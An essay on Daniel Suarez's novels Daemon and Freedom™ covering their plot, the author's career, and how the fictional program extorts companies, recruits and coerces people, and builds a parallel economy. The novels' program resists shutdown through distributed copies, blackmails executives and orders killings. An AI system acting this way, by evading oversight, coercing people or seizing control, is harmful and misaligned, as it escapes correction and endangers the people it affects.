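# Daniel Suarez's Daemon and Freedom™: software that runs businesses through hired people

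## The two novels and their author

*Daemon* (2006) and *Freedom™* (2010) are two novels by the American writer Daniel Suarez that form a single story. A computer game designer dies, and programs he wrote beforehand find the news of his death online and begin to carry out his plans. They move money, break into companies' computers, and hire people, some of them to kill. By the second book, a separate economy has grown up around these programs, with its own ranks and towns. Booksellers file both novels under techno-thrillers, a genre whose plots depend on technology that already exists or nearly does.

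### Four computing terms

The first novel takes its title from a programming term. Penguin Random House, the publisher, explains daemons as programs that run silently in the background and wait for a particular event or time before they act. Every networked computer has dozens. One accepts incoming email, and another starts the backup at two in the morning. Suarez also plays on the older meaning: a character in the second book reminds the detective hero that the word goes back to the guardian spirits of Greek myth. The program in the novel waits for its author's obituary. From here on, "the Daemon" means that program and all the others it starts. It is a distributed program, meaning that its parts run on a great many computers at once, so the police cannot stop it by unplugging a single machine.

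When Suarez was writing, criminals were already using botnets to run software across many computers in this way. A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely by an operator, usually without their owners noticing. Security people call the infected machines bots or zombies. Operators use them to send spam, spread more infections or knock websites offline by flooding them with requests.

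In a massively multiplayer online game, thousands of people share an imaginary world over the internet. Players take on quests, earn points that raise their characters' levels and trade goods with strangers, and the world keeps running after they log off. The dead man made his fortune from such games. Suarez, a keen player, told Publishers Weekly in 2008 that they matter even to people who never play them, because millions of players connect over the same networks that carry online banking and email. In the novels, the games are first a recruiting ground and later the model for how the Daemon's followers organise themselves.

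Narrow AI is software that does particular tasks without any general understanding, such as a spam filter, a chess program, or a system that calculates credit scores. Its opposite, usually called strong or general AI, could think about anything, like the talking computer HAL in the film *2001*. The Daemon is narrow AI, and much of what sets the books apart follows from that.

### Suarez before the novels

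Suarez grew up in New Jersey and studied English literature at the University of Delaware, intending to become a novelist. He moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s. In *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (2015), for the German magazine *Phantastisch*, he recalled writing his first business software there while managing commercial real estate, and said the detour lasted nearly two decades. The *About the Author* page of his website describes him as a former senior systems analyst to Fortune 1000 companies. According to the review site Mal Warwick on Books, he taught himself to program, and his clients were in defence, finance and entertainment.

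Suarez wrote *Daemon* in his spare time while still working as a consultant. The firms that the Daemon takes over are like those whose systems he was paid to look after, and he knew how few people inside them understood how those systems fitted together. His literary models were William Gibson, Neal Stephenson and Bruce Sterling, who all write about how technology affects society.

### Publication, and a film that never came

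Suarez finished the manuscript of *Daemon* in 2004 but could not sell it. Literary agents thought it was too long and complex, according to JR Peck's review on the technology site Slashdot, which took the story from *Wired*. Eleven years later, Suarez recalled being told repeatedly that it was "too technical" for a general audience.

Suarez and his wife published *Daemon* themselves in December 2006 through their own company, Verdugo Press, using a print-on-demand service. The cover gave the author as Leinad Zeraus, which is Daniel Suarez spelled backwards. He told Publishers Weekly that he reversed his name because the web was full of Daniel Suarezes, while the new name gave him the first ten pages of Google's results to himself. Sales began at a few dozen copies a month, according to a book review on the novelist Hugh Howey's website. The book then spread by word of mouth among programmers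 and bloggers, and *Wired* ran an article about it in April 2008.

The contract came within weeks. In *Daemon is about to be a bestseller*, Rick Klau (2009), a Google employee and early champion of the novel, reported that Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, had put Suarez in touch with the futurist Peter Schwartz, who had connections at the publisher Dutton. Dutton issued *Daemon* in hardback in January 2009 under the author's real name, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list that year. *Freedom™* followed in January 2010. Suarez had researched it by travelling around the American Midwest for months in 2008, at the time of the financial crash, and much of the sequel takes place in farm towns there. Its German title is *Darknet*.

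Schwartz had been a consultant on *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a teenager's hacking almost starts a nuclear war. One of its screenwriters, Walter Parkes, was by then negotiating for the film rights to *Daemon*. In January 2009 Slice of SciFi's *“Daemon” Optioned* (2009) repeated a Reuters report that Parkes and Laurie MacDonald would produce the film for Paramount Pictures. An option gives a studio the exclusive right to make a film for a limited time. That May, according to Slice of SciFi's *Screenwriters For “Daemon” Announced* (2009), Paramount hired Parkes and David DiGilio to write the script. The film was never released. The option probably lapsed in December 2012, although Suarez told Kuhr in May 2015 that the rights had come back to him "recently". He also said he was trying to turn the two books into a television series.

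He has written full-time since, usually about one technology per book: autonomous drones in *Kill Decision* (2012), gene editing in *Change Agent* (2017), asteroid mining in *Delta-v* (2019). His next novel, *Shadow Zone*, due in March 2027, returns to the idea of a program in control. According to his website, an AI and its robotic weapons guard a billionaire's bunker on the eve of nuclear war.

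### The story

Matthew Sobol, the 34-year-old genius behind the game company Cyberstorm Entertainment, dies of brain cancer. His obituary sets off the Daemon, which begins by killing two programmers who had unknowingly helped him build it. Peter Sebeck, a police detective in Thousand Oaks, California, takes the case but soon loses it to the FBI, whose agents die in Sobol's booby-trapped mansion. Jon Ross, a hacker with a false identity, is the first to work out that a dead man is behind the killings. Natalie Philips, a cryptographer at the National Security Agency, comes to lead the government's task force.

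Meanwhile the Daemon spreads through hundreds of companies and recruits operatives to carry out its tasks. Brian Gragg, an identity thief, joins by beating a hidden level in one of Sobol's games and, under the name Loki, becomes the most powerful operative. Charles Mosely, a convict, receives his freedom and a new identity in return for work that includes murder. Anji Anderson, a television reporter who has just lost her job, receives stories to report.

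Her stories help to ruin Sebeck. False evidence makes it look as if he invented the Daemon to cover up a multimillion-dollar fraud. The government knows the Daemon is real, but it fears what the Daemon would do to the companies it has infected, so it convicts Sebeck and sentences him to death. The public concludes that the Daemon was a hoax. The Daemon fakes the execution, and Sebeck wakes up with a task from Sobol, which is to justify the freedom of humanity. Loki wrecks the task force's base, and the Major, a nameless Defense Department officer loyal to military contractors, suppresses the evidence.

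In *Freedom™* the American economy is failing and most people still believe in the hoax. The operatives share a private network called the Darknet (no relation to the real "dark web") and are using it to build self-sufficient towns. Sebeck travels among them. Ross joins them, but Philips refuses. The Major sends private armies against the towns, and he captures and tortures Loki. His employers plan to let the Daemon ruin most of the world's corporations and then take control of it through a flaw that Sobol planted in its code as bait. The Daemon broadcasts the plot and wipes out the plotters' fortunes. Loki storms their ranch so cruelly that his fellow operatives give him bad ratings and he loses his rank, and the Daemon's machines finally corner the Major. In the last scenes Sebeck represents the people protected by the power Sobol has built. *Daemon & Freedom* (Hibbert, 2012) recounts that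 Sobol offers to give up this power, and the representative answers that the Daemon should go on running things.

### A program that does not think

Stories about computers taking over the world had been appearing for half a century before *Daemon*. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2010), a book blog, describes most of them as implausible to laughable because they give machines human abilities, or ways of affecting the physical world, that machines do not have. It describes *Daemon* as getting this right.

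One of the novel's characters explains that the Daemon is "not a thinking, talking, sentient machine" but narrow AI, a set of specific rules that search for recognisable patterns or events. Each rule pairs a trigger with an action, such as sending a particular message when a particular headline appears. The Daemon has no general intelligence to handle events that Sobol did not foresee. It also has very few ways to act physically without people. Driverless cars and sword-carrying robot motorcycles do some of the killing, but somebody has to build them. The Daemon needs people for nearly everything else, including Gragg for his technical skill, Mosely for violence, and Anderson to put a story on television.

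Suarez believed that something like this could happen. In his 2008 talk *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality*, given at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, he told his audience to forget about HAL. "Bots", by which he meant any program that acts without supervision, were already setting credit scores and reading licence plates, and they were spreading because they were useful. He compared them to parasites, which can be dangerous without being clever. He worried most that automation would let a few people run a society that the rest no longer understood. The worst case he described was a smaller accident, similar to the plot of *Daemon* but without the malice, in which the only person who knows the password to a company's bot dies and the bot carries on by itself. *Weak AI Will Win*, a blog post written the day after the talk, summed up his argument that people can lose control well before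 any machine becomes conscious, because they are already handing over their decisions.

Readers disagree about how narrow the Daemon's intelligence is. The P2P Foundation's page *Daemon* quotes one who calls it "a relatively simple artificial intelligence". The page also reproduces an interview in which the German technologist Frank Rieger suggested to Suarez that the Daemon was vastly complex, implausibly accurate and well beyond what software developers could then build. Rieger's description fits the novels better. Ross finds that the Daemon is a step ahead of everyone who investigates it, and the bait in its code deceives a well-funded enemy long after its author's death. A few hundred when-this-then-that rules could not do this. Suarez attributes the Daemon's abilities to Sobol, who has a measured IQ of 220 and thought of everything before he died. A reader can enjoy that, but it requires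 one man to have predicted the behaviour of the FBI, the NSA and several armies.

Part of the difficulty goes away in the second book, where the cleverness comes increasingly from living people. In *A New Hegemonic Hope*, a study of the two novels, the literary scholar Giguère (2013) observes that the Daemon has "no subjective presence" and gains its power by motivating large numbers of people whom the economy has treated badly. He quotes Loki, who tells an NSA agent that she is wrong to picture the operatives as automatons obeying orders: "The Daemon's darknet is just a reflection of the people in it." Loki is not a neutral witness, but his remark fits the plot, since the operatives create the towns, the ranks and most of the inventions in *Freedom™* themselves.

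Suarez has not changed his view of machines. According to *What Makes Human Intelligence Unique in the Age of AI?* (2026), the podcast network TWiT's summary of a November 2026 interview, he argues that current AI models are not conscious and work best in narrow, well-defined domains. The second claim is hard to accept of systems that can draft a contract, write a program and prove a theorem in one afternoon. But it does fairly describe the Daemon, which can do only what Sobol provided for and must find people to do the rest.

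## How the Daemon controls companies and directs people

The Daemon earns an income from the companies it takes over and spends much of it on getting people to do things. Fourmilab highlights a remark by the NSA analyst hunting the program: "It doesn't hack systems. It hacks society." The Daemon does break into a great many systems, but the remark is otherwise fair, because the break-ins mostly serve to put people to work.

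### The obituary

Suarez (2008), in *Chapter 1:// Execution*, prints the notice that triggers the Daemon, a short item from the Reuters business pages that gives Sobol's name, age, employer and illness. A program can act on a death by comparing news stories with a list of words, without understanding what death is.

One contributor to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling devices, objected that a different Matthew Sobol might have died first and triggered the Daemon. A second contributor replied that very few men of that name can have worked at CyberStorm and died of brain cancer. The reply is sound because each further word that has to appear makes a false alarm less likely, and the name, employer and illness together are close to unique.

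The first result is a murder, which an innocent man helps carry out. Joseph Pavlos, a CyberStorm developer, dies when he rides his motorcycle into a cable stretched across the path. According to pheloniusfriar's *Book Report* (2022), a chapter-by-chapter summary written for a university course on forecasting, a maintenance contractor raised the cable to follow a computerised work order. As far as he could tell, it was an ordinary job for an ordinary customer.

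Sobol had used people this way while he was alive, including Pavlos. Suarez conceded to Frank Rieger that no single person could write the Daemon, and said that Sobol used many such unwitting developers.

### Where the money comes from

Early in the novel, the NSA cryptographer Natalie Philips works out where the Daemon's starting capital came from. Kevin Carson's review quotes her report that tens of millions of dollars left Sobol's accounts for foreign banks immediately after his death. He had also taken out large lines of credit in the months before, and that money went overseas the same day. The banks expected a rich man of 34 to live long enough to repay them, but Sobol knew he would not, so some of the Daemon's first funds belong to his creditors.

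Philips worries less about the amount of money than about its owner. She asks her colleagues to imagine a program that never dies, can buy goods and services, and has "no fear of punishment".

Savings run out, so the Daemon needs an income as well. Its first regular income comes from gambling and pornography websites. According to pheloniusfriar, those that agree to hand over 10 per cent survive, and the Daemon floods the others with traffic until they go out of business. These sites are easy victims because they earn nothing while they are offline and many would rather not call the police. Carson says the Daemon also collects protection money from the criminal gangs it allows to keep operating. Ordinary companies start paying later and pay a smaller share. They are still paying in the second book. Publishers Weekly's *Freedom™* describes Sobol's bots as "siphoning money" from multinational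 corporations.

### Thousands of copies and no centre

The Daemon runs on a peer-to-peer network, in which computers pass messages directly to one another and no central computer controls them. Philips guesses that each component has perhaps thousands of copies, and that the Daemon can rebuild itself after losing a certain share of them.

Some invented figures show how much the copies help. Suppose the authorities find and wipe a random 99 of every 100 infected machines. If a component exists in only five copies, the chance that they destroy all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. If it exists in a thousand copies, the chance that they destroy them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies will survive, and they can make more.

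The calculation holds only if chance decides whether each copy survives. If every copy has the same flaw, anyone who finds it can remove them all at once. The plotters in *Freedom™* believe they have found such a flaw, but it is bait that Sobol left for them.

Each component also does very little, so capturing one reveals little. pheloniusfriar describes a forgotten server in an industrial part of China that scans news feeds for a particular phrase, sets off the next event when the phrase appears, and then destroys itself. Philips's team later intercepts a terabyte of the Daemon's commands and needs a month on its best computers to decrypt them, after which it can match only one command to a real-world event.

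Suarez admitted that such a system would make all sorts of errors. He argued that a failure might be fatal to one thread (a chain of instructions) or to the person following it, but that the rest would carry on. He wrote scenes in which the Daemon broke down or left a follower stuck in a "hopeless logic loop", but cut them because they slowed the story, so the Daemon in the novels is more reliable than the one he had in mind.

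### The ultimatum

The companies do not notice the Daemon arriving. At one multinational investment firm, the chief technology officer tells the chief executive that something took over their entire network months ago. By then it is too late to do anything about it, and Sobol sets out the terms in a recording.

Sobol tells the executives that his Daemon now runs their computers, that business will go on as before, and that their systems may even work better. He warns that if they contact the authorities, the Daemon will erase the company's data as soon as it detects the contact. He says that over the years they will be glad they did not resist, especially when they "take market share from those companies that did defy it".

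Sobol also tells them about Sacculina, a parasite that grows into a crab's body and brain and makes the crab work for it. *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), a literary study of the two novels, quotes his account. "Successful parasites don't kill us; they become part of us," he says. The comparison explains why the levy is small, since a parasite that lives off its host does best when the host stays healthy.

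According to *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), the security company Palo Alto Networks' list of books that people in the trade should read, firms that comply with the Daemon give up a small percentage of their revenue. The money from thousands of them pays for the growing Darknet. The Daemon erases all the data and backups of the many firms that refuse.

At the investment firm, several departments notice that their offline spreadsheets no longer match the company's accounts, because money is missing. The chief executive goes looking for his technology officer and ends up in a seemingly endless corridor under the building. There the Daemon injures him with a sound weapon, and he learns that he must cover for the missing money or die. Once he has hidden the Daemon's levy in this way, he can hardly go to the police without confessing to fraud.

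An unsigned essay in the newsletter Interpretating Culture compares this to a mafia protection racket, in which the victim gives up control in exchange for security. The comparison works, except that a mafia victim can hope the gangster will die, go to prison or settle for less, while Sobol is already dead and the program he left has no way to process an appeal.

The Daemon also needs people inside each firm. Software on a company's network can read its email but cannot hear two directors talking in a car park or see a manager putting a spare copy of the accounts in a safe. Carson notes that insiders are easy to find, because years of layoffs and benefit cuts have left many disgruntled employees. Even when the insiders do nothing, an executive who knows that some of his staff work for the Daemon, but not which ones, cannot safely ask anybody for help.

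Governments receive an offer too. Philips's team deciphers a message that gives them partial use of the Daemon's power to destroy a company's data, which they could turn against businesses or foreign states. In an accompanying video, Sobol advises them to befriend and protect the Daemon so that it will protect their country. The American government instead forms a secret task force to destroy the Daemon.

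### Why each firm pays

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the executive's reasons for paying are. A firm has revenue of $1 billion a year and a profit of $80 million, and investors value it at ten times its profit, or $800 million. The Daemon takes 1 per cent of revenue, or $10 million a year. Also valued at ten times the yearly amount, the levy costs the owners $100 million. If the Daemon erases all the firm's data, the firm cannot bill its customers or pay its staff, and the owners lose the full $800 million.

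Refusing therefore makes sense only if the executive thinks the chance of erasure is below 100 in 800, or one in eight. Sobol only has to persuade him that the chance is higher than that, and each ruined competitor makes erasure seem more likely.

The ruined competitors also leave customers behind. Suppose the industry has ten firms of this size and the Daemon destroys the four that refuse. If their customers move to the remaining six, each survivor's revenue rises to about $1.67 billion and its profit to $133 million. After a levy of nearly $17 million, it keeps about $117 million, compared with $80 million before the Daemon arrived. Sobol's promise about market share is true, and the firms that pay benefit when others refuse.

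The firms could still do better by acting together. Suppose 1,000 companies are infected and could clean out their systems in one weekend, with government help, for $30 million each. The clean-up works if at least 900 take part. If fewer do, the Daemon survives and erases every company that joined.

| What the firm does | What it costs the owners (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Pays the levy for good | $100 million |
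| Refuses alone, and loses its data | $800 million |
| Refuses along with at least 899 others | $30 million |

Everybody would prefer the last row, but an executive who joins is betting $800 million on what hundreds of strangers will do. With these figures, he needs to be about 91 per cent sure that enough of them will join before the bet is better than paying. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody runs off after a hare. The 91 per cent figure is optimistic because it assumes that firms that stay out go on paying. If a successful clean-up frees everyone, an executive gains by joining only when his firm happens to be the nine-hundredth to join, and he would do better to keep quiet and let the others take the risk.

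People normally solve such problems by talking to each other, but here the firms do not know which others are infected, and the Daemon punishes anyone it catches asking for help. In one episode, a government operative gives the chief executive of an investment firm a list of the companies under the Daemon's control. Loki kills the executive with a pack of driverless cars and takes the list. According to pheloniusfriar's summary, he is using it to hunt the secret task force, but the firms would also have needed it to act together.

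Many still refuse. Some executives presumably think the recording is a bluff and put the chance of erasure well under one in eight. The government's hoax story makes that mistake more likely, since anyone who believes it has good reason to ignore a video from a dead man.

### Tasks, rewards and the news

Suarez got the idea for the rest of the system from his day job designing databases for companies. In Techland's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he recalled thinking, "this algorithm we're working on tells a thousand people what to do". This led him to wonder what someone could do with a few bots in the right places. In the early 2000s, programs at warehouses and delivery firms already decided where each box went, and people carried it there.

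In the interview with Rieger, Suarez described the Daemon as "a logic tree", though a large one spread over many computers. A logic tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. The Daemon starts with the goals of infecting corporate networks, finding human followers through consumer data and social networks, and managing what they do. To manage them, it repeatedly posts a task with a reward for doing it or a threat for not doing it, then scans several public news feeds to see whether the task is done. The result determines what it posts next.

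Suarez said the Daemon relies on its human followers as its "eyes and ears" because it does not understand any of the events it follows. They are reliable because they have a stake in its survival.

Programs like the Daemon have trouble with open-ended replies, so Sobol limits how people can respond. The Daemon usually speaks to them by telephone through interactive voice response, the technology behind automated phone menus, which plays a question and recognises only a few answers. Hon (2014), in *Episode Sixty Four* of his technology newsletter, points out that characters can generally answer only yes or no. He also notes that the places where the Daemon tests people are built like video game levels, with only one thing to do next. In one scene Gragg, the future Loki, follows an instruction in a garage and is immediately angry with himself for obeying. Ross makes a similar observation in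 the novel, saying that Sobol's AI succeeds because it manipulates people and does not need to anticipate them.

Hon finds the Daemon's news-reading the hardest part to accept. He compares the Daemon to an elaborate recipe on If This Then That, a web service that lets users link a trigger to an action, and asks where the mistakes are, since nobody in the novel sets off the wrong event by using the wrong words in a headline. A spam filter learns from thousands of examples of spam, but there is no comparable collection of news reports about, say, a siege that ends in a massacre. Sobol would have had to think of the right keywords for every event in advance.

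For some events, Sobol gets around Hon's objection by supplying the words himself. Before Sebeck's arrest, Sobol's voice tells him by phone to say, when he is about to die, that he accepts the Daemon. Sebeck says it on death row in an interview with Anji Anderson, a reporter working for the Daemon, who puts it in the news. The server in China is set to detect this phrase, and a false alarm is very unlikely because hardly anybody else would say it. The objection still holds for events that Sobol could not script.

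### One job: the car builders

A small workshop in *Daemon* goes through the cycle at least twice. It has a Haas mini mill, a compact machine that cuts metal automatically, following instructions in a computer file. The men there convert cars and motorcycles into driverless ones to the Daemon's specifications.

The first task is to build a car. The builders receive the specification and release the finished car into the desert, where it drives away. Operatives who complete such jobs earn network credits, the Daemon's own currency, and levels, which give them access to better equipment.

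It is less obvious how the Daemon checks that this job is done. A car driving off into the desert makes no headlines, so the Daemon can't rely on the news feeds that Suarez described to Rieger. Presumably it knows it has the car when the car connects to its network, which must happen before the Daemon can use it. By the time of the later killings, confirmation seems to be immediate. *From Parasite to Symbiont* quotes the message that Mosely receives after one of them: "Confirmed. Two thousand network credits." Reading the news suits the early Daemon, which has few people and devices. As it acquires more of both, it has better ways of checking.

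The Daemon gives the builders a harmless-looking job first, as a cautious recruiter would. When they finish it, a new three-dimensional plan file appears on one builder's workstation. He opens it and sees a machine whose only purpose is to kill people. He and his colleagues build it. Refusing is much harder than it was at the start, because they have already taken the Daemon's rewards for work they would have trouble explaining to the police.

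Near the end of the novel, the Daemon divides jobs into much smaller steps. Strangers follow spoken directions from their phones, which track their location. One person hands a part to another, who joins two parts together and passes them on, and nobody knows more than a single step. Together they assemble and deliver the weapon for an attack on a group of spammers. Following the same plan, the Daemon's operatives kill more than 6,000 spammers in 83 countries. Carson reports that the volume of spam falls by 80 per cent.

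Hon compares the scene to a ballroom full of people who follow instructions in their earpieces to perform a complicated dance that none of them has learned. He doubts that the location tracking would be precise enough or that the phone batteries would last. People are also unreliable, but the Daemon could deal with this as it deals with lost computers, by keeping spares. It could afford them because each person has so little to do. If, to use invented figures again, a job takes ten people in a row and each does as instructed 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. With a second person standing by at every step, it succeeds about 97.5 per cent of the time.

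### How the Daemon finds people and keeps them

The Daemon recruits Gragg through Sobol's *Over the Rhine*, a game set in the Second World War. Gragg plays it while hiding from a Filipino gang that he cheated, after letting his partner die in his place. A computer-controlled German officer speaks to him and sets him a riddle whose solution is a pair of map coordinates. Gragg goes there and finds a wireless connection that opens a hidden level, where the officer sends him to break into a protected network. Inside a building, a voice questions him under threat of death. Finally, a recording of Sobol praises him, and he kneels in front of the screen and weeps.

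A program that understands nothing can run this selection because every stage has a result it can check. The riddle has one right answer, and Gragg either gets into the network or doesn't. The recording at the end requires no information about him except that he got that far, since Sobol could be fairly sure that anyone who did would be clever, alone and short of admiration. Sobol's main message is "Society threw you away." He then tells Gragg that he sees promise in him and needs soldiers with his qualities.

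Palo Alto Networks argues for recruiting in online games because good players learn to organise large groups of people around the world, judge the strengths and weaknesses of a team and its opponents, and plan operations. Its example is a January 2014 battle in the space game *EVE Online*. More than 5,000 players took part, and they lost ships worth over $200,000 in real money.

Charles Mosely has no such skills. He is in a maximum-security prison, where he has to sell magazine subscriptions from a call centre. One day the Daemon speaks to him on the line and promises to look after him in return for his services. Within a day the prison service moves him twice, each time to a less secure jail, and then lets him go. Prisons move people according to their records, which the Daemon can change, so it doesn't need to bribe any guards.

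The Daemon can also change people's records back. When Mosely hesitates, it warns him that it could return him to prison, and according to TV Tropes it might give him a child molester's record. He goes where he is told, and there a machine straps him down and drugs him. A voice then interrogates him inside a brain scanner, again under threat of death, to find out whether he can be trusted. He passes and becomes one of the Daemon's killers.

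Mosely asks only for help for the son he has not seen since before he went to prison. The Daemon finds the boy working for drug dealers, and Mosely takes him from them to an excellent boarding school. Interpretating Culture argues that the ideal operative has nothing to lose, citing the questions recruits must answer about family and religion. Mosely is a counterexample. The warning about prison was enough to make him obey, but he has much more reason to stay loyal once his son's future also depends on the Daemon.

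Anderson, out of work after a media merger, ignores the Daemon's first call. The second time, the voice offers her an exclusive story if she follows its instructions. One of her first assignments is to secretly film Sebeck with his mistress. Soon she is a consultant to a firm called Daedalus Research, which she assumes the Daemon owns, and is earning more than she ever has. *From Parasite to Symbiont* quotes the passage in which she feels "oddly secure for the first time in her life". Suarez adds that she thinks of herself as a kept woman. She is well worth her pay to the Daemon, which follows the world through the news and so gains a great deal from employing someone who produces it.

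### Pay, status, fear and belief

Each of these people has more than one motive, but one usually dominates. Anderson works mainly for money and the career that comes with it. The car builders also work for pay, which in their case includes levels. Gragg wants status, and as Loki he gets a high rank, a private army of cars, and a shirt that lets him sense his surroundings through his skin. The executives act out of fear. Mosely does too at first, but gratitude for his son later makes him harder to classify.

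Some of these motives are harder for the Daemon to use than others. Pay uses up money that it has to take from somebody. Status is easy to provide, because the Daemon awards the ranks itself and can create as many as it likes. Fear takes more work than it seems to, because frightened people look for a way out. The Daemon has to watch them constantly and carry out its threats when they disobey. It can do this to a few thousand executives whose computers it already controls, but frightening millions of people into building towns would be much harder.

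Recruits' belief in the project matters little in the first book. Carson describes the early recruits as thousands of people, disproportionately misfits and sociopaths, who give way in the sequel to millions of ordinary people seeking a better life. People who believe in the project will look for work without being paid to and report problems without being threatened. They can also think of new tasks, which Sobol's rules could not.

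Sobol supplied the Daemon's first tasks himself, but as operatives rose in rank they began to issue and manage their own, and each one added to the logic tree. Suarez told Rieger that by the time the Daemon had millions of followers, it was no longer what Sobol had envisioned. By then it relied on its followers' votes to determine whether a task had gone well.

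## The separate economy in Freedom™

Operatives in *Freedom™* use the Darknet to find one another and decide whom to trust. Much of what they trade comes from small towns in the American Midwest.

### Labels, levels and scores

D-Space, the Darknet's layer of virtual objects, comes from Sobol's games. In an online game, a sword or a shop sign is an entry in a database that records where it is, who owns it and what it does, and the player's computer draws whatever lies nearby. Sobol keeps the software but replaces the game's map with the real world. Kevin Carson, an anarchist writer who reviewed both novels in 2010, quotes the scene in which government investigators realise that Sobol is using satellite positioning to "convert the Earth into one big game map". Operatives see the map through glasses with a display inside the lens. A label floats over each operative's head, and almost any object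 can have one too. Ordinary GPS can be several metres out, so real glasses would also need cameras to put each label in the right place.

The investigators could not track the Daemon's factions because the factions had been meeting in D-Space, which outsiders cannot see. At first D-Space holds only the Daemon's own programs. Rick Howard, a computer security specialist, notes in his *Book Review* that operatives later fill it with programs and data sets they made.

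Each operative has one of two hundred levels, which sets his or her powers on the Darknet. Each also has a reputation score, based on other operatives' ratings and visible to anyone wearing the glasses. Matt Cutts, who then led Google's team against web spam, called the scoring "a bit of a cross between Whuffie and PageRank" in his *Book Review*. Whuffie is a public measure of esteem that replaces money in a 2003 novel by Cory Doctorow. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, counts each link to a page as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that many others link to.

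That weighting makes cheating harder. If a swindler persuades fifty new recruits to praise him while ten established customers complain, a simple count favours him by 50 to 10. But if each recruit's vote has a weight of 0.1 and each established customer's a weight of 2, he loses by 20 to 5. The Darknet also makes it hard to vote twice, because it identifies people by their bodies. The Major, the operatives' chief enemy, has to cut out Loki's eyes and tongue and remove his fingertips to steal his account.

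Public scores seem at odds with what Suarez has said about privacy. He complained to Kuhr that the internet had "made complete surveillance cheap", and he wanted networks that make it impractical to spy on ordinary people. On the Darknet, operatives can all read each other's records, whereas a company or a spy agency reads everybody's and keeps its own closed. That is an improvement for the people inside, although it would not reassure anyone who wanted to be left alone.

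Loki keeps great power despite a bad reputation. He is spiteful to everyone and rated dreadfully for it, but he is at level 56, and his level gives him command of the driverless cars. Ray Palen (2011), who reviewed the novel for the website Bookreporter, enjoyed the scene in which a man pushes in front of Loki in a shop. Loki bankrupts him, wrecks his credit and sets the police on him over unpaid parking tickets. After Loki's massacre at the plotters' ranch, operatives give him a flood of bad ratings, and the avatar of Roy Merritt cuts him down to level 10. Merritt was an FBI commander who fought the Daemon so stubbornly that its operatives came to revere him. After the Major murdered him, they built a level-200 avatar in his memory. The Darknet can therefore discipline a powerful operative, but in this case it does so only after the killings.

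### Greeley, Iowa

The real Greeley is a farm town of fewer than 300 people. In the novel it is the centre of a holon, a community that produces most of its own food, energy and goods. Arthur Koestler coined the word in 1967 for something that is both whole in itself and part of something larger, such as a cell in a body.

Carson quotes a nearby farmer who raises cattle on prairie grasses instead of corn. Chickens follow the cattle, eating insect larvae out of the manure and fertilising the soil with their droppings. The farmer has two ten-kilowatt wind turbines and stores energy in flywheels, which are heavy spinning wheels. If the turbines average a fifth of their full output, they produce about 35,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what three American households use, which would run a farmhouse and some machinery. The farmer depends on Greeley for electronics, precision parts, tools and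 software, and the town depends on the farms for food and raw materials.

On Main Street, workshops stand open to the pavement. Customers examine D-Space models, haggle with machinists and order the plans from the Darknet, and computer-controlled milling machines cut the parts. Sharing the plans makes small workshops plausible. Suppose a good water pump costs $50,000 to design. A workshop that sells ten of them cannot afford that, but if a thousand holons split the cost, they pay $50 each, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Making the pump will still cost more than in a large factory.

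No small town can make the microchips that the glasses and milling machines need. A few enormous plants made them in 2010 and still do. The holons therefore depend on the world economy they are trying to leave, and on the levy that thousands of frightened companies pay to the Daemon.

Suarez told Techland that he wanted regions that could look after themselves within a hundred or two hundred miles, though he was not asking everyone to farm. Americans, he said, got their trash cans from 8,000 miles away. He argued that a very efficient system works well until something unexpected happens, and then a great deal fails at once. He also thought that people who do not answer to a distant power can make their own decisions, which he called the heart of democracy. The A.V. Club's *Daniel Suarez* credited him with "a true believer's passion for regional sustainability" but found it a less exciting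 premise than a program that takes over the world.

Hank Fossen, another farmer near Greeley, joins through his daughter Jenna. The company Halperin Organix has been planting its patented seeds on his land so that it can sue him. Jenna promises that the lawsuit will go away because the family now has "level 4 legal protection". This protection presumably involves threats against Halperin, though nobody threatens Fossen.

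### Who writes the rules

When Rieger asked whether self-improving software might one day produce something like the Daemon, Suarez answered that the nearest thing already existed: a crowd of people working within a reputation system. For example, an operative might think of a better way to rotate crops and post it as a task. Others try it and vote on the result, and a good vote makes the next farmer more likely to try it. This lets the Daemon run an economy that keeps changing without understanding the work people do in it.

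It also moves control from Sobol's script to the operatives, though not equally. In the same answer, Suarez complained that credit-scoring systems end up in the hands of "a caste of high-tech priests who alone know their dark mysteries". A little later he said the Daemon was evolving through "its own priestly caste", meaning its high-ranking operatives. People like Loki rose first. Ordinary operatives can outvote them on whether a task succeeded, but that is a weaker power than deciding what the tasks will be.

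Suarez had seriously proposed something close to the Darknet. In his 2008 talk, he called for a new encrypted internet, "hard-coded with democratic values", that only verified humans could enter. It would have augmented-reality tools for spotting bots and a few tame bots to help. In the novel, an untamed bot builds the network with values that one man chose.

Sobol orders Sebeck to justify the freedom of humanity. According to Giguère, Sobol believes that citizens lack the will and the insight to change their society, so he reverses the usual burden of proof and requires people to show that they deserve to be free of the Daemon. Sebeck follows a thread through D-Space that he can see only with the glasses, and the whole Darknet watches his progress. He is in Greeley when private armies surround it.

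### The people who want the Daemon for themselves

The men who send those armies call their project Operation Exorcist, but they want to own the Daemon. Carson describes the order they have in mind as neofeudal, with surveillance of everyone and armed drones to enforce it. One character argues that a knight in armour could beat almost any number of peasants and that a modern elite force can do the same to a mass army, so "we return to feudalism—landless serfs and a permanent ruling class". The history is shaky, since Flemish townsmen on foot destroyed an army of French knights at Courtrai in 1302. Still, rulers who no longer need the common people to fight for them have less reason to give them rights.

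Suarez himself has argued that automation can undermine democracy. *Vom Dämonischen* (Barberi 2012), an essay in the Austrian journal *Medienimpulse*, quotes an interview in which he says that cheap armed drones would corrode democratic institutions, because the powerful do not share power unless they have to. Speaking to Techland about work, he said that the more efficient a system becomes, the fewer people it needs, and that this "goes counter to democracy".

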